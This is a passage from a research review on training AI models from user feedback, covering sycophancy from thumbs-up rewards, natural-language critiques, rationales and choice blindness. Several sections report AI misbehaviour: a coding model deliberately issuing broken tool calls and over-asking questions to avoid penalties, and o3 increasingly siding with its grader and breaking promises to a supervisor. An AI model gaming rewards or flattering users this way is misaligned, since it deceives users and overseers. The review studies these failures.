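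The company is more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed when combined, and it believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said users' feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

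A small change in the weight of a reward can make training favor flattery over honesty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main reward but loses by 2 points on clicks. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and clicks 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.4. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.2.

OpenAI didn't report a comparison between versions trained with and without the clicks, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from them. It's clearer why the trial with users didn't reveal the problem. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates as one measure in such trials, and a model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well on that measure whether or not its answers are better.

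It's also debatable whether this was misattribution in the strict sense. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves, not from a failure to model them. If people click thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them, a reward model that rewards agreement has correctly learned why they clicked. The mistake is then to treat the click as a judgment of the answer's quality, and modeling clicks more accurately wouldn't help. The paper instead proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, which requires a reliable way to detect agreement.

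A second source of judgments can give an earlier warning. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot for social conversation. When the developers compared version 12 with its predecessor, a reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new version's answers higher 70.7% of the time, but one trained on internal testers' conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. After release, active users talked to the chatbot 2.9% less than with the previous version. The developers now treat a large gap between the two reward models, or a win rate above 65%, as a sign that training has gone too far. But their final measure was engagement, so a flattering chatbot that people enjoyed using could have passed.

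### What Cursor's coding model learned from its users

The team behind Composer, the coding model of the software company Cursor, also train on users' reactions. In a controlled comparison using Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that this training had several benefits:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
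| Response time | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, but they suggest reactions can improve a model even when nobody knows the reason for each one. Over many sessions, bad code probably produces more complaints than good code, even if complaints also have other causes.

The training also taught Composer two bad habits. One involved tool calls, the fixed-format requests the model issues to read files or run commands. The team originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue broken calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty.

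Suppose a successful edit earns 1 point, a failed one loses 1, and a discarded example counts as 0. On a task with a 30% chance of success, trying has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so a broken call, which is discarded and scores 0, is the better choice. The same is true for every task with less than a 50% chance of success. The team fixed the problem by counting broken calls as bad examples.

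Composer also learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, which makes this habit harder to spot than a broken call. But nothing in the reward discouraged the model from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

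In both cases, penalizing bad code also discouraged the model from trying to write code at all. Users wanted to teach it to write the risky edit correctly, or to ask only if the request was unclear.

Missing reactions cause similar problems elsewhere. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that some answers are more likely than others to get a reaction. A developer who counts only the reactions may therefore be measuring which kinds of answers people react to.

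Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes such tricks harder to get away with, because users who want to get work done will complain, which effectively turns each trick into a bug report. This is partly convincing. Users do notice when nothing gets done, but their reactions didn't correct the reward by themselves. The team had to see that the rate of edits was falling and work out why.

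### Learning what the grader wants

A model may also learn to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, instead of the people whose wishes the scores are supposed to represent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows its users, as long as the grader rewards what the users want.

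The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the two disagree. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards single quotation marks in code while users prefer double ones, and the other copy read the reverse. They then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

grader gap = share of single quotes when the grader wants them − share of single quotes when users want them

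A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to describe both preferences, because if they described only the grader's, the model might treat it as the users' preference too.

The team applied this test to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law on three points of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more at later stages in all three conflicts. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the gap between them changed much less. The increase was clear for short programming problems, but small or uncertain for some longer exercises.

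They then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and can finish its task only by breaking the promise. The documents described a grader and a company leadership that wanted opposite things. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke its promise:

| Training stage | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
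|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to a model that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The cheating model's average grader gap on one point of style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second cheating model showed a smaller increase, from 2 to 15 points, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had picked up the habit less strongly.

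The method isn't fully reliable. A model trained specifically to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four sets of tasks, though less than before that training. The main result comes from a single training run and versions of o3 without the safety training that normally follows. Training on the invented documents might have changed more than the model's beliefs, but this wouldn't easily explain why the later stages moved towards the grader and not towards the other parties.

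Reward-seeking models are harder to correct. Suppose a developer penalises the date-library agent for the leap-year bug by adding a test for 29 February. An agent that wants to write working code has a reason to check other unusual dates too, but a reward-seeking agent may learn only that the grader now tests 29 February. Both agents will pass the new test, so to tell them apart the developer would need to try dates that the agent has no reason to expect anyone to check.

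## Natural-language feedback: turning a written objection into an update

A maintainer who closes the date-library pull request can rule out most possible explanations with one short comment. "This breaks on 29 February" locates the fault. "No new dependencies, please" names a requirement the change violates, though it leaves open whether the rule is hers or her employer's. "We still support the old runtime" gives the agent the fact it lacked.

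In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much such details help. They damaged good answers to hard questions, mostly about code and maths, for example by reversing a comparison or deleting an essential step. Two models then tried to repair the answers, either with simulated user feedback of three strengths or with none. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of feedback added to the share of answers repaired.

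| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B (a much smaller model) |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how to fix the error | +9 | +32 |
| Points out the problem | +6 | +17 |
| Only states that the answer is wrong | +3 | +10 |

Gemini repaired 86% of the answers without any feedback, which left less room for feedback to help. Even the single word "wrong" helped a little, probably because it prompted the models to look for an error.

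These repairs happen within one conversation and don't change the model's weights. To make the improvement last, a developer has to turn the comment into an update.

### Comparing the answer with and without the complaint

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a model can often correct itself once it has read a complaint. Their method trains the model to do better before anyone complains:

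1. The model answers a request, and the user sends a follow-up message.
2. The same model receives the request again, with the follow-up attached as a hint. It doesn't write a new answer. The method only calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) of the old one.
3. Tokens that have become more likely get a positive score, and tokens that have become less likely get a negative one.
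4. Training raises or lowers the probability of each token accordingly, for the case where the model sees the request alone.

The score is

score of a token = ln(probability with the follow-up in view ÷ probability without it)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Both probabilities take into account the tokens that come earlier in the answer.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the scores could look like this:

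| Token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| the comma | 0.70 | 0.07 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 |
| each of the last three tokens | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Most of the penalty falls on the comma, because the answer should have ended there. The tokens after "YES, water" are as predictable as they were before the complaint, so they get no penalty. The correct part of the answer gets a small reward. A single penalty for the whole answer would have made "YES" less likely too.

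Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that training on these scores amounts to maximising what the user wants if people choose their follow-ups according to the standard choice formula and the model revises its probabilities by Bayesian inference. Real users and models don't meet these assumptions exactly, so the practical results matter more.

The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. The conversations came from a collection that favours those in which users expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. The table shows the scores of two of the models before and after training.

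| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 → 51.9 | 37.9 → 46.1 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 → 85.0 | 81.9 → 83.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (maths and code) | 14.0 → 15.5 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 → 16.2 | 8.0 → 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 → 63.3 | 58.1 → 58.0 |

The other two models, both versions of Olmo3-7B, gained less than two points on every benchmark. These gains are modest, but the method needed no ratings or reward model. With a random sample of conversations, Qwen3-8B gained less and lost 0.6 points on maths and code.

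The improvement came from the follow-ups, not the old answers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the old answers directly, its AlpacaEval score fell by half, to 18.9.

The method also gives scores close to zero when a follow-up isn't feedback, such as when a user asks for an email to a colleague and then asks what 27 × 4 is. If the user instead asks for a more formal version, informal words such as "Hey" get strongly negative scores.

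But the method has no step for working out why the user objected. Suppose the maintainer replies, "We're in a release freeze." Given that message, the model would be less likely to write the library swap, so the swap's tokens get negative scores. Training then makes the swap less likely in response to the original request, which doesn't mention a freeze. The same would happen if she mentioned the old runtime instead. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

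This matters less if the updated model serves only the person who gave the feedback. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly answers, an AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% after 200. When the researchers reversed a user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Real users are harder to learn from than these simulated ones, which were instructed to comment only on the style they preferred.

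### Training first attempts on later revisions

Another approach is to let the model revise its answer and then learn from the revision. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, study cases where critiques are available during training but not afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations that contain critiques taught the model to revise well, but on most tasks it improved first attempts little more than training without critiques did. Song and colleagues propose two methods for improving first attempts.

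The first trains the model to give its revised answer straight away:

1. The model attempts a task several times, and a critic comments on each attempt.
2. The model revises each attempt in the light of the comment.
3. A program or an AI judge scores all the attempts and revisions.
4. Training makes a revision more likely as a first answer if it scored above the average first attempt, and less likely if it scored below.

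How much the model learns from a revision depends on which average its score is compared with. Suppose a quarter of the first attempts are correct (scoring 1, with 0 for the others) and, after critique, every revision is correct. If training compared the revisions with each other, they would all be average and the model would learn nothing. Compared with the first attempts, each revision has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which shrinks to zero as the first attempts improve.

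The second method adds to ordinary reinforcement learning by also training the model to predict what the critic will write about an attempt. This should help most when success is rare. On one puzzle, the untrained model succeeded about once in a thousand attempts, so it would rarely receive a reward for success, but every failed attempt can get a critique. A model trained this way can also critique and revise its own drafts without an outside critic, though the benefit levels off after a few rounds.

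The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. The table shows how well the learner did on its first attempt.

| Task | Untrained | Rewards only | Trained on revisions | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (who is lying?) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
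| AIME24 (harder competition maths) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench (stories, marked out of 10) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

The gains were largest where the test problems closely resembled the training problems. Training on revisions worked less well when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct.

Human objections may not help as much as the critic's did. The critic was about thirty times the size of the learner, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger model's knowledge. A maintainer's comment is usually shorter than the critic's, and it may be wrong. Scoring the revisions gives some protection, because a revision made worse by a bad critique gets a lower score. Tests can provide that score if the maintainer reports a leap-year bug. But no test can show that she is right to want fewer dependencies, so a developer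 would need another way to judge that revision.

### The dispute over real conversations

Researchers disagree about how much of this benefit remains when the feedback comes from ordinary users. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, asked whether the content of a complaint is useful beyond the fact that someone complained. They collected chatbot answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, generate replacements in two ways. One used only the user's request, and the other also used the rejected answer and the complaint.

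They then trained two models on each set of replacements, using LMSYS conversations, which come mostly from people testing chatbots, and WildChat conversations, which are closer to everyday use. Each pair in the table gives the score after training on answers written from scratch, then the score after training on answers that used the complaint.

| Conversations | Model trained | MT-Bench | WildBench |
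|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but hurt in all four on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants. Training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes and follow the actual request less closely.

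The data were also noisy. In fully labelled conversations, only 61% of the messages that the automatic detector flagged as feedback were feedback, and the detector found only 36% of all the feedback. Praise was also unreliable, because some users praised a chatbot for agreeing to a harmful request.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback from real users is useful and that the usual way of evaluating it hides the benefit. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had models revise the original answers with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3.1 Pro then read the complaint and judged whether each revision had addressed it.

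| Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The researchers also had the judge choose the better of the two revisions. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge should have chosen it. For Gemini 3 Flash, the judge chose the fixed revision in 34% of 215 such cases and the unfixed one in 63%. For Qwen3-8B, it chose the fixed revision in 54% of 274 cases.

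They think that AI judges have trouble recognising a correction they couldn't have made themselves. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen's revisions to the deliberately damaged answers. Gemini chose the fixed answer 88% of the time when it could repair the damage unaided, and 72% when it had needed feedback. The judges also seemed to favour polish, since revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style and fewer of substance.

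A simpler explanation for part of the result is that the judge comparing the two revisions was given the earlier conversation but not the complaint. If the complaint contained something only the user knew, the judge had little chance of telling which revision was right. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On LMSYS, their reward model preferred the answer that used the complaint over one written from scratch in only 19% of cases when it wasn't given the complaint, but in 48% when it was. Even 48% is no advantage, so the missing complaint may not explain the whole result.

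The figures of 89% and 70% also depend on what the judge counts as fixed. Human annotators who checked samples of the verdicts agreed well with the judge on the damaged answers (kappa of 0.81), but only weakly on 63 real cases (0.24). Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every case gets the same verdict. For example, if the annotator and the judge each called 85% of revisions fixed, they could agree on about 81% of cases and still have a kappa of 0.24. Even so, the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The comparison also favours feedback, because one of the two revisions was written with the complaint in view and then marked on whether it met that complaint.

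The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues trained models and tested them on new requests, while Don-Yehiya and colleagues only revised answers within a conversation, though they expect their findings to hold for training. A complaint can help improve the answer it refers to even if it is a bad guide to answering other people.

### Whose answers should change

Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe, gets one, and then says it should be vegan. The next recipe in that conversation should be vegan, but the exchange is no reason to make pasta recipes vegan for everyone. The request may not even apply to the same person next week, since she may be cooking for a guest this time.

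This example comes from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who found many such complaints in their data and built a filter for them. The filter uses a language model to check whether acting on a complaint would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. It keeps complaints about factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems or missing essential information, and removes those about taste or personal circumstances.

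The filter passed 47.9% of the complaints. A person who reviewed 165 of its decisions agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3% and didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest. If the filter is roughly right, about half of real complaints would be bad lessons for a model that everyone shares.

A developer could still use many of the other complaints to adapt answers for the person who made them, but the filter doesn't separate a lasting preference from a passing need. *UPSHIFT* (2026) tries to learn a user's preferences by pooling evidence from many follow-ups while leaving the model's weights frozen. A single follow-up may only move the task along, and the user's goals may change. The hypothesis is that the shifts many such messages cause in the model's internal representations have a stable part that reflects what this user prefers. If so, pooling would preserve a wish for short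 answers that comes up in most conversations and largely remove a single request for vegan pasta.

### Which tasks should change

When a correction applies to only some of a person's requests, the update also needs to be limited to those requests. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who doesn't want emojis in emails to their boss. A model that learns this too broadly will also drop emojis from messages to friends.

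Their method turns one sentence of feedback into training data that covers both sides of the boundary. Another piece of feedback in the paper asks for code without explanations in response to specific Python coding questions. The method handles it as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes requests to which the feedback applies, such as one for a basic queue in Python.
2. It also writes requests that look similar but fall outside the feedback, such as a question about good C++ libraries.
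3. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing dataset.
4. The model answers all of them as it normally would. For the requests in step 1, it also revises its answers to follow the feedback.
5. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers for the requests in step 1, and to keep giving its original answers to all the others.

The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B with 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half of them, and GPT-4 wrote the rest. They measured how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, on a scale from −1 to 1, and how much its behaviour changed where it should have stayed the same, on a scale from 0 to 1.

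| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Unwanted change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Put the feedback in every prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| The same, but reason first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Train only on requests where it applies | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Train on both sides of the boundary | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Training on examples of both where to change behaviour and where to leave it alone produced less improvement but much less unwanted change. Without the examples of where to leave behaviour alone, training did worse on both measures. In a smaller test, the researchers trained the model separately on two pieces of feedback and added the two sets of weight changes together. The combined model followed each piece of feedback about as well as the model trained on that piece alone.

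Newer models are probably better at ignoring an instruction that doesn't apply, so putting the feedback in the prompt may now work better than it did in 2024. The test was also easier than real use in that the researchers had designed every piece of feedback to apply only in certain contexts. If a maintainer wrote "too many dependencies", GPT-4 would have to guess whether she also minds dependencies that only the project's tests use. The generated requests at least make this guess visible, so she could correct it before training.

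### Trying out a requirement before adopting it

An agent can also misread which requirement a comment refers to. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) therefore treats each requirement the agent extracts from a comment as a proposal to test. If a user rejects a film because they wanted "something from the 90s", the algorithm provisionally limits its search to films from that decade. It then recommends films that fit and adopts the requirement only if none of the user's replies contradicts it.

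In a film-recommendation test with simulated feedback, this approach succeeded in 90% of runs, compared with 23% for the best version that adopted every requirement immediately. With half of the extracted requirements replaced by wrong ones, the success rates fell to 60% and 8%.

The main drawback is that testing tries the user's patience, since every test is another complete recommendation. With only one test per requirement, the algorithm succeeded in 65% of runs and needed 4.4 rounds of feedback on average. A film fan might tolerate that, but a maintainer is unlikely to review four more pull requests. The algorithm also has to recognise when a reply contradicts a requirement. In a version that didn't use the requirements named in comments, the share of runs that found a suitable list fell from 57% to 21% when a language model replaced the rule-based detector.

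The algorithm applies these requirements only within one task and doesn't change any weights. Testing them first seems even more worthwhile before a lasting update. If the maintainer complains about dependencies, the agent could offer her a version without any and store the preference only if she accepts that version.

### Thanks, sarcasm and other unclear reactions

Some comments contain no requirement, and it can be unclear whether they are rejections. *Learning through Discernment* describes a small shopping agent that trained every night on the attempts its simulated users seemed to approve of. One user whose purchase had failed thanked the agent warmly for trying and left. A separate model that interpreted users' reactions gave the message the top score. Three of the five agents using this version of the interpreter learned from one to three such messages on the first night, stopped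 buying almost anything and never recovered.

The next version of the interpreter first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort don't count, so the agent learns nothing from them. If the verdict is clear, the interpreter estimates the score it implies, from 0 (wrong) to 100 (exactly right). The agent also learns nothing if the interpreter isn't confident enough of either judgment.

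After a clear rejection, the agent tries again based on what the user wrote. It changes only the size if the comment is "I said size 9", but rereads the request and starts again if the comment is "No, that's not what I asked". If the second attempt succeeds, the agent learns from it.

On reactions recorded in the earlier experiment, the first question reduced the share of polite complaints and give-ups that the interpreter mistook for success from 15.8% to 1.0%. The interpreter also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. The test somewhat favoured the new version, because the guide used to label its training data included an example almost identical to the message the old version had misread.

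Even Qwen3-32B, the much larger model whose labels the interpreter was trained on, still had difficulty with politeness and sarcasm. It had also written some of the reactions, and when it labeled those, it classed about half of the politely unhappy ones and about half of the sarcastic ones as approval.

After two weeks, four of the five agents that used the new interpreter scored between 53 and 60 out of 100, close to the 63 scored by agents that learned from the true outcomes. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single give-up. By day 60, the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons came from failed attempts. They received only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the agents that learned from true outcomes, but the cause of the decline is unknown.

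Even a clear and sincere verdict can be wrong if the person couldn't check the result. In a customer-service test, simulated customers often thanked the agent for changes to bookings or orders that it had not made correctly, because they couldn't see the company's database. The interpreter classified their reactions correctly, yet the agent had failed the task in 80% of the conversations accepted for training. The larger of the two agents tested completed 23% of its tasks before this training and 4% after it.

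## Asking for reasons, and how far to trust the answers

A maintainer who closes an AI agent's pull request without comment may still explain why if asked. Her answer is a rationale, the reason a person gives for a judgment, which may differ from what caused the judgment. The agent has to decide whether the answer is worth her time, how to ask for it, and how far to believe it.

### Four ways to ask

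| Format | Example question | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | "Why did you close this?" | She can name a cause nobody expected | She may write something vague, or nothing |
| Menu of reasons | "Was it a bug, the extra packages, the timing or something else?" | Takes one click | The real reason may be missing from the list |
| Question about one feature | "Were the extra packages a problem?" | Easy to answer and to act on | The question may suggest the answer |
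| Follow-up in conversation | "You said it looks risky. Which part?" | Can make a vague objection specific | Takes the most time |

A newer problem with free text is that people can have an AI write their reasons for them. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) ran every written reason through a detector for AI text and excluded the participants who had used AI.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) tested a menu of reasons in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. For 350 pairs of routes taken by a simulated off-road robot, a person chose the better route and ticked one or more reasons, such as safe clearance or a shorter path. The reward model learned to predict both the choice and the reasons. The researchers compared this with a remedy that needs no reasons and instead penalizes scores that are very large or jump sharply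 from one moment to the next (called "smoothing" in the table). Three people then judged the resulting robots' routes without knowing which robot had taken each route.

| Reward model trained on | Robot reached the goal | Judges preferred its route |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices, with smoothing | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with smoothing | 73.3% | 80.0% |

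The reasons helped, but smoothing helped more. When the learned reward had half as much influence on the robot, the differences were smaller, and the robot that used both reasons and smoothing reached the goal most often. A developer should therefore try easier improvements to the reward model before asking people for more work.

When an output has both strengths and weaknesses, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends asking about each quality separately instead of asking for one overall verdict, and offering an "unsure" option. If many people choose "unsure", the question may be unclear.

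A specific question can suggest a reason the person didn't have. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) finds that reasons written by GPT-4o can sway how plausible people think an answer is. An agent that asks "Was it the extra packages?" could get a yes from a maintainer who hadn't noticed them. Asking an open question first, and a specific one only if the reply is vague, reduces this risk.

### Why people explain so little

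Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about correcting chatbots and found four barriers to good feedback:

- The chatbot loses track of the goal, so people restart the conversation or do the work themselves.
- People can't easily check whether an answer is right or whether the chatbot followed their correction.
- They know that something is wrong but can't put it into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask.
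- They give too little detail, often because repeating the request is easier.

The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot interface meant to lower these barriers. Users can highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions side by side, or ask the chatbot to explain how it interpreted their feedback. They can also open a "huddle", a side panel where they answer short questions from the model until a vague reaction becomes a specific request.

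Twenty people used FeedbackGPT for one writing task and ordinary ChatGPT for another, with both tasks based on their own experience. The researchers then rated every message in which a participant gave feedback.

| Feedback messages | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to the goal of the task | 32% | 58% |
| Say specifically what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Are clearly worded | 78% | 85% |
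| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in clarity (p = 0.463). Participants felt they were expressing themselves better, but they still wrote things like "Need one more version". They didn't rate the finished text or their own productivity significantly higher, and nine of the 20 felt the burden of giving the right feedback still fell on them.

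The interface offered all these tools at once, so the study can't show how much the huddle's questions contributed. It also measured whether feedback was specific, not whether it was true. A maintainer could highlight one line, write a precise objection to it, and still have closed the pull request because of the release freeze.

### Learning from what people leave out

What a reason leaves out is also informative. If the maintainer says only that a change adds too many packages, she probably didn't object to its length. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* to learn more from each comparison. The title refers to pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people convey beyond their literal words.

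Suppose the maintainer prefers change A to change B and says, "B adds too many packages."

| | New packages | Files changed | Time to read dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0 | 5 | 40 ms |
| B (rejected) | 3 | 20 | 10 ms |

The method works as follows:

1. It treats the features she didn't mention, the files and the speed, as irrelevant to this choice.
2. It makes copies of the pair with those values exchanged. In one copy, A changes 20 files and B changes 5. In another, A takes 10 ms and B takes 40 ms. In a third, both values are exchanged.
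3. It labels A as the preferred change in every copy.
4. It also asks which value of each feature she prefers, such as fewer packages or more, and trains the reward model on these answers together with the choices.

The original pair gave the reward model no way to separate an objection to the packages from an objection to the number of files. Across the four pairs, only the number of packages always matches her choice. With k unmentioned features, the method can add up to 2ᵏ − 1 pairs, so if a person mentions two of six features, it could add 15.

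Peng and colleagues tested the method on choices between mushrooms with six features, using simulated people who always gave the true reasons. The reward model became accurate with fewer comparisons than one trained on choices alone, and the benefit was greatest when only one of the six features mattered. The method also did better on flight bookings, where the descriptions came from real people and GPT-4 turned them into lists of relevant features.

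In a study with 36 people, those who answered questions about features and also described the important ones didn't take significantly longer than those who only made choices, or report significantly more difficulty or frustration. But each group had only 12 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The participants also knew exactly why one mushroom was better because the researchers had given them a scoring rule, which someone explaining her own taste doesn't have.

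The assumption about silence can also be wrong. Suppose B mishandles 29 February, but the maintainer stopped reading when she saw the packages. The method would create a pair in which the preferred change has the leap-year bug, and the reward model would learn that the bug doesn't matter. Peng and colleagues limit this error by exchanging only the values that occur in that comparison, instead of assuming the feature never matters. They also note that some features are hard to exchange, such as a text's toxicity. An agent could avoid the leap-year problem by asking, "Apart from the packages, would you have merged it?"

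### Training on reasons as well as choices

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add a written reason to each preference pair. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. The model has to predict both the preferred answer and the reason:

training penalty = ordinary preference penalty − γ × ln(probability the model gives to the reason)

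The number γ sets how much weight the reasons get. The penalty is larger when the model assigns a low probability to the correct reason, so training pushes the model to learn what distinguished the two answers.

Just and colleagues got all their reasons from a language model, not from the people whose preferences the reasons were supposed to explain. They showed the model each pair of answers, told it which one had won, and asked why. In the main experiments they used Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same small model they went on to train.

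On one dataset, ordinary DPO levelled off after about 9,000 pairs, when GPT-4o preferred its answers to the starting model's about 60% of the time. Training with reasons reached that level with 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. The model trained with reasons also gave answers less than a fifth as long as those from ordinary DPO and scored slightly higher on a trivia test (35.7% against 34.9%).

The quality of the reasons mattered a great deal. When the researchers shuffled the reasons so that each was attached to a different pair, the model trained on them won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the original reasons. When they reversed the meaning of each reason, the resulting model won 10%.

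These results show that a relevant explanation helps a model learn from a choice, even if nobody knows whether it was the person's actual reason. The finding is less useful for diagnosing a rejection. A model asked why the maintainer closed the library swap cannot discover an undocumented freeze, and training on its guess could reinforce a false lesson.

### Explaining a choice nobody made

People can also give false reasons without meaning to. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 online workers doing the kind of task that produces training data for chatbots. Each worker read 20 requests and picked the better of two AI responses to each. For ten of the requests, a new page then showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one", with a request to justify the choice. Four of those ten pages showed the response the worker had not chosen.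 The pages had no labels and didn't include the other response.

Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four swaps. In the other 182 trials, participants wrote justifications that were about as long as those for genuine choices and took about as much time to write.

In one case, the request was to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response that linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate because it mentioned the brightest object in the sky.

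Wu also sorted all 200 justifications by which response their content came from.

| Content of the justification | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that this isn't the response they chose | 18 | 9% |
| Matches the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matches the swapped response | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

The share of clearly invented reasons was therefore 21%, not 91%. In more than a third of the trials, people described what they had liked about their real choice, although the page displayed something else. A developer who stored that text would attach an accurate reason to the wrong response. (Language models did the sorting. Wu checked the results by hand, but no independent group of people repeated it.)

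Psychologists call this failure to notice a swapped choice "choice blindness". The idea builds on older doubts about stated reasons. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on everyday confabulation, describes a study in which Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson asked people to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. People strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but no one gave its position as a reason. Confabulation means answering a question without knowing the answer or intending to deceive, when "I don't know" would have been accurate.

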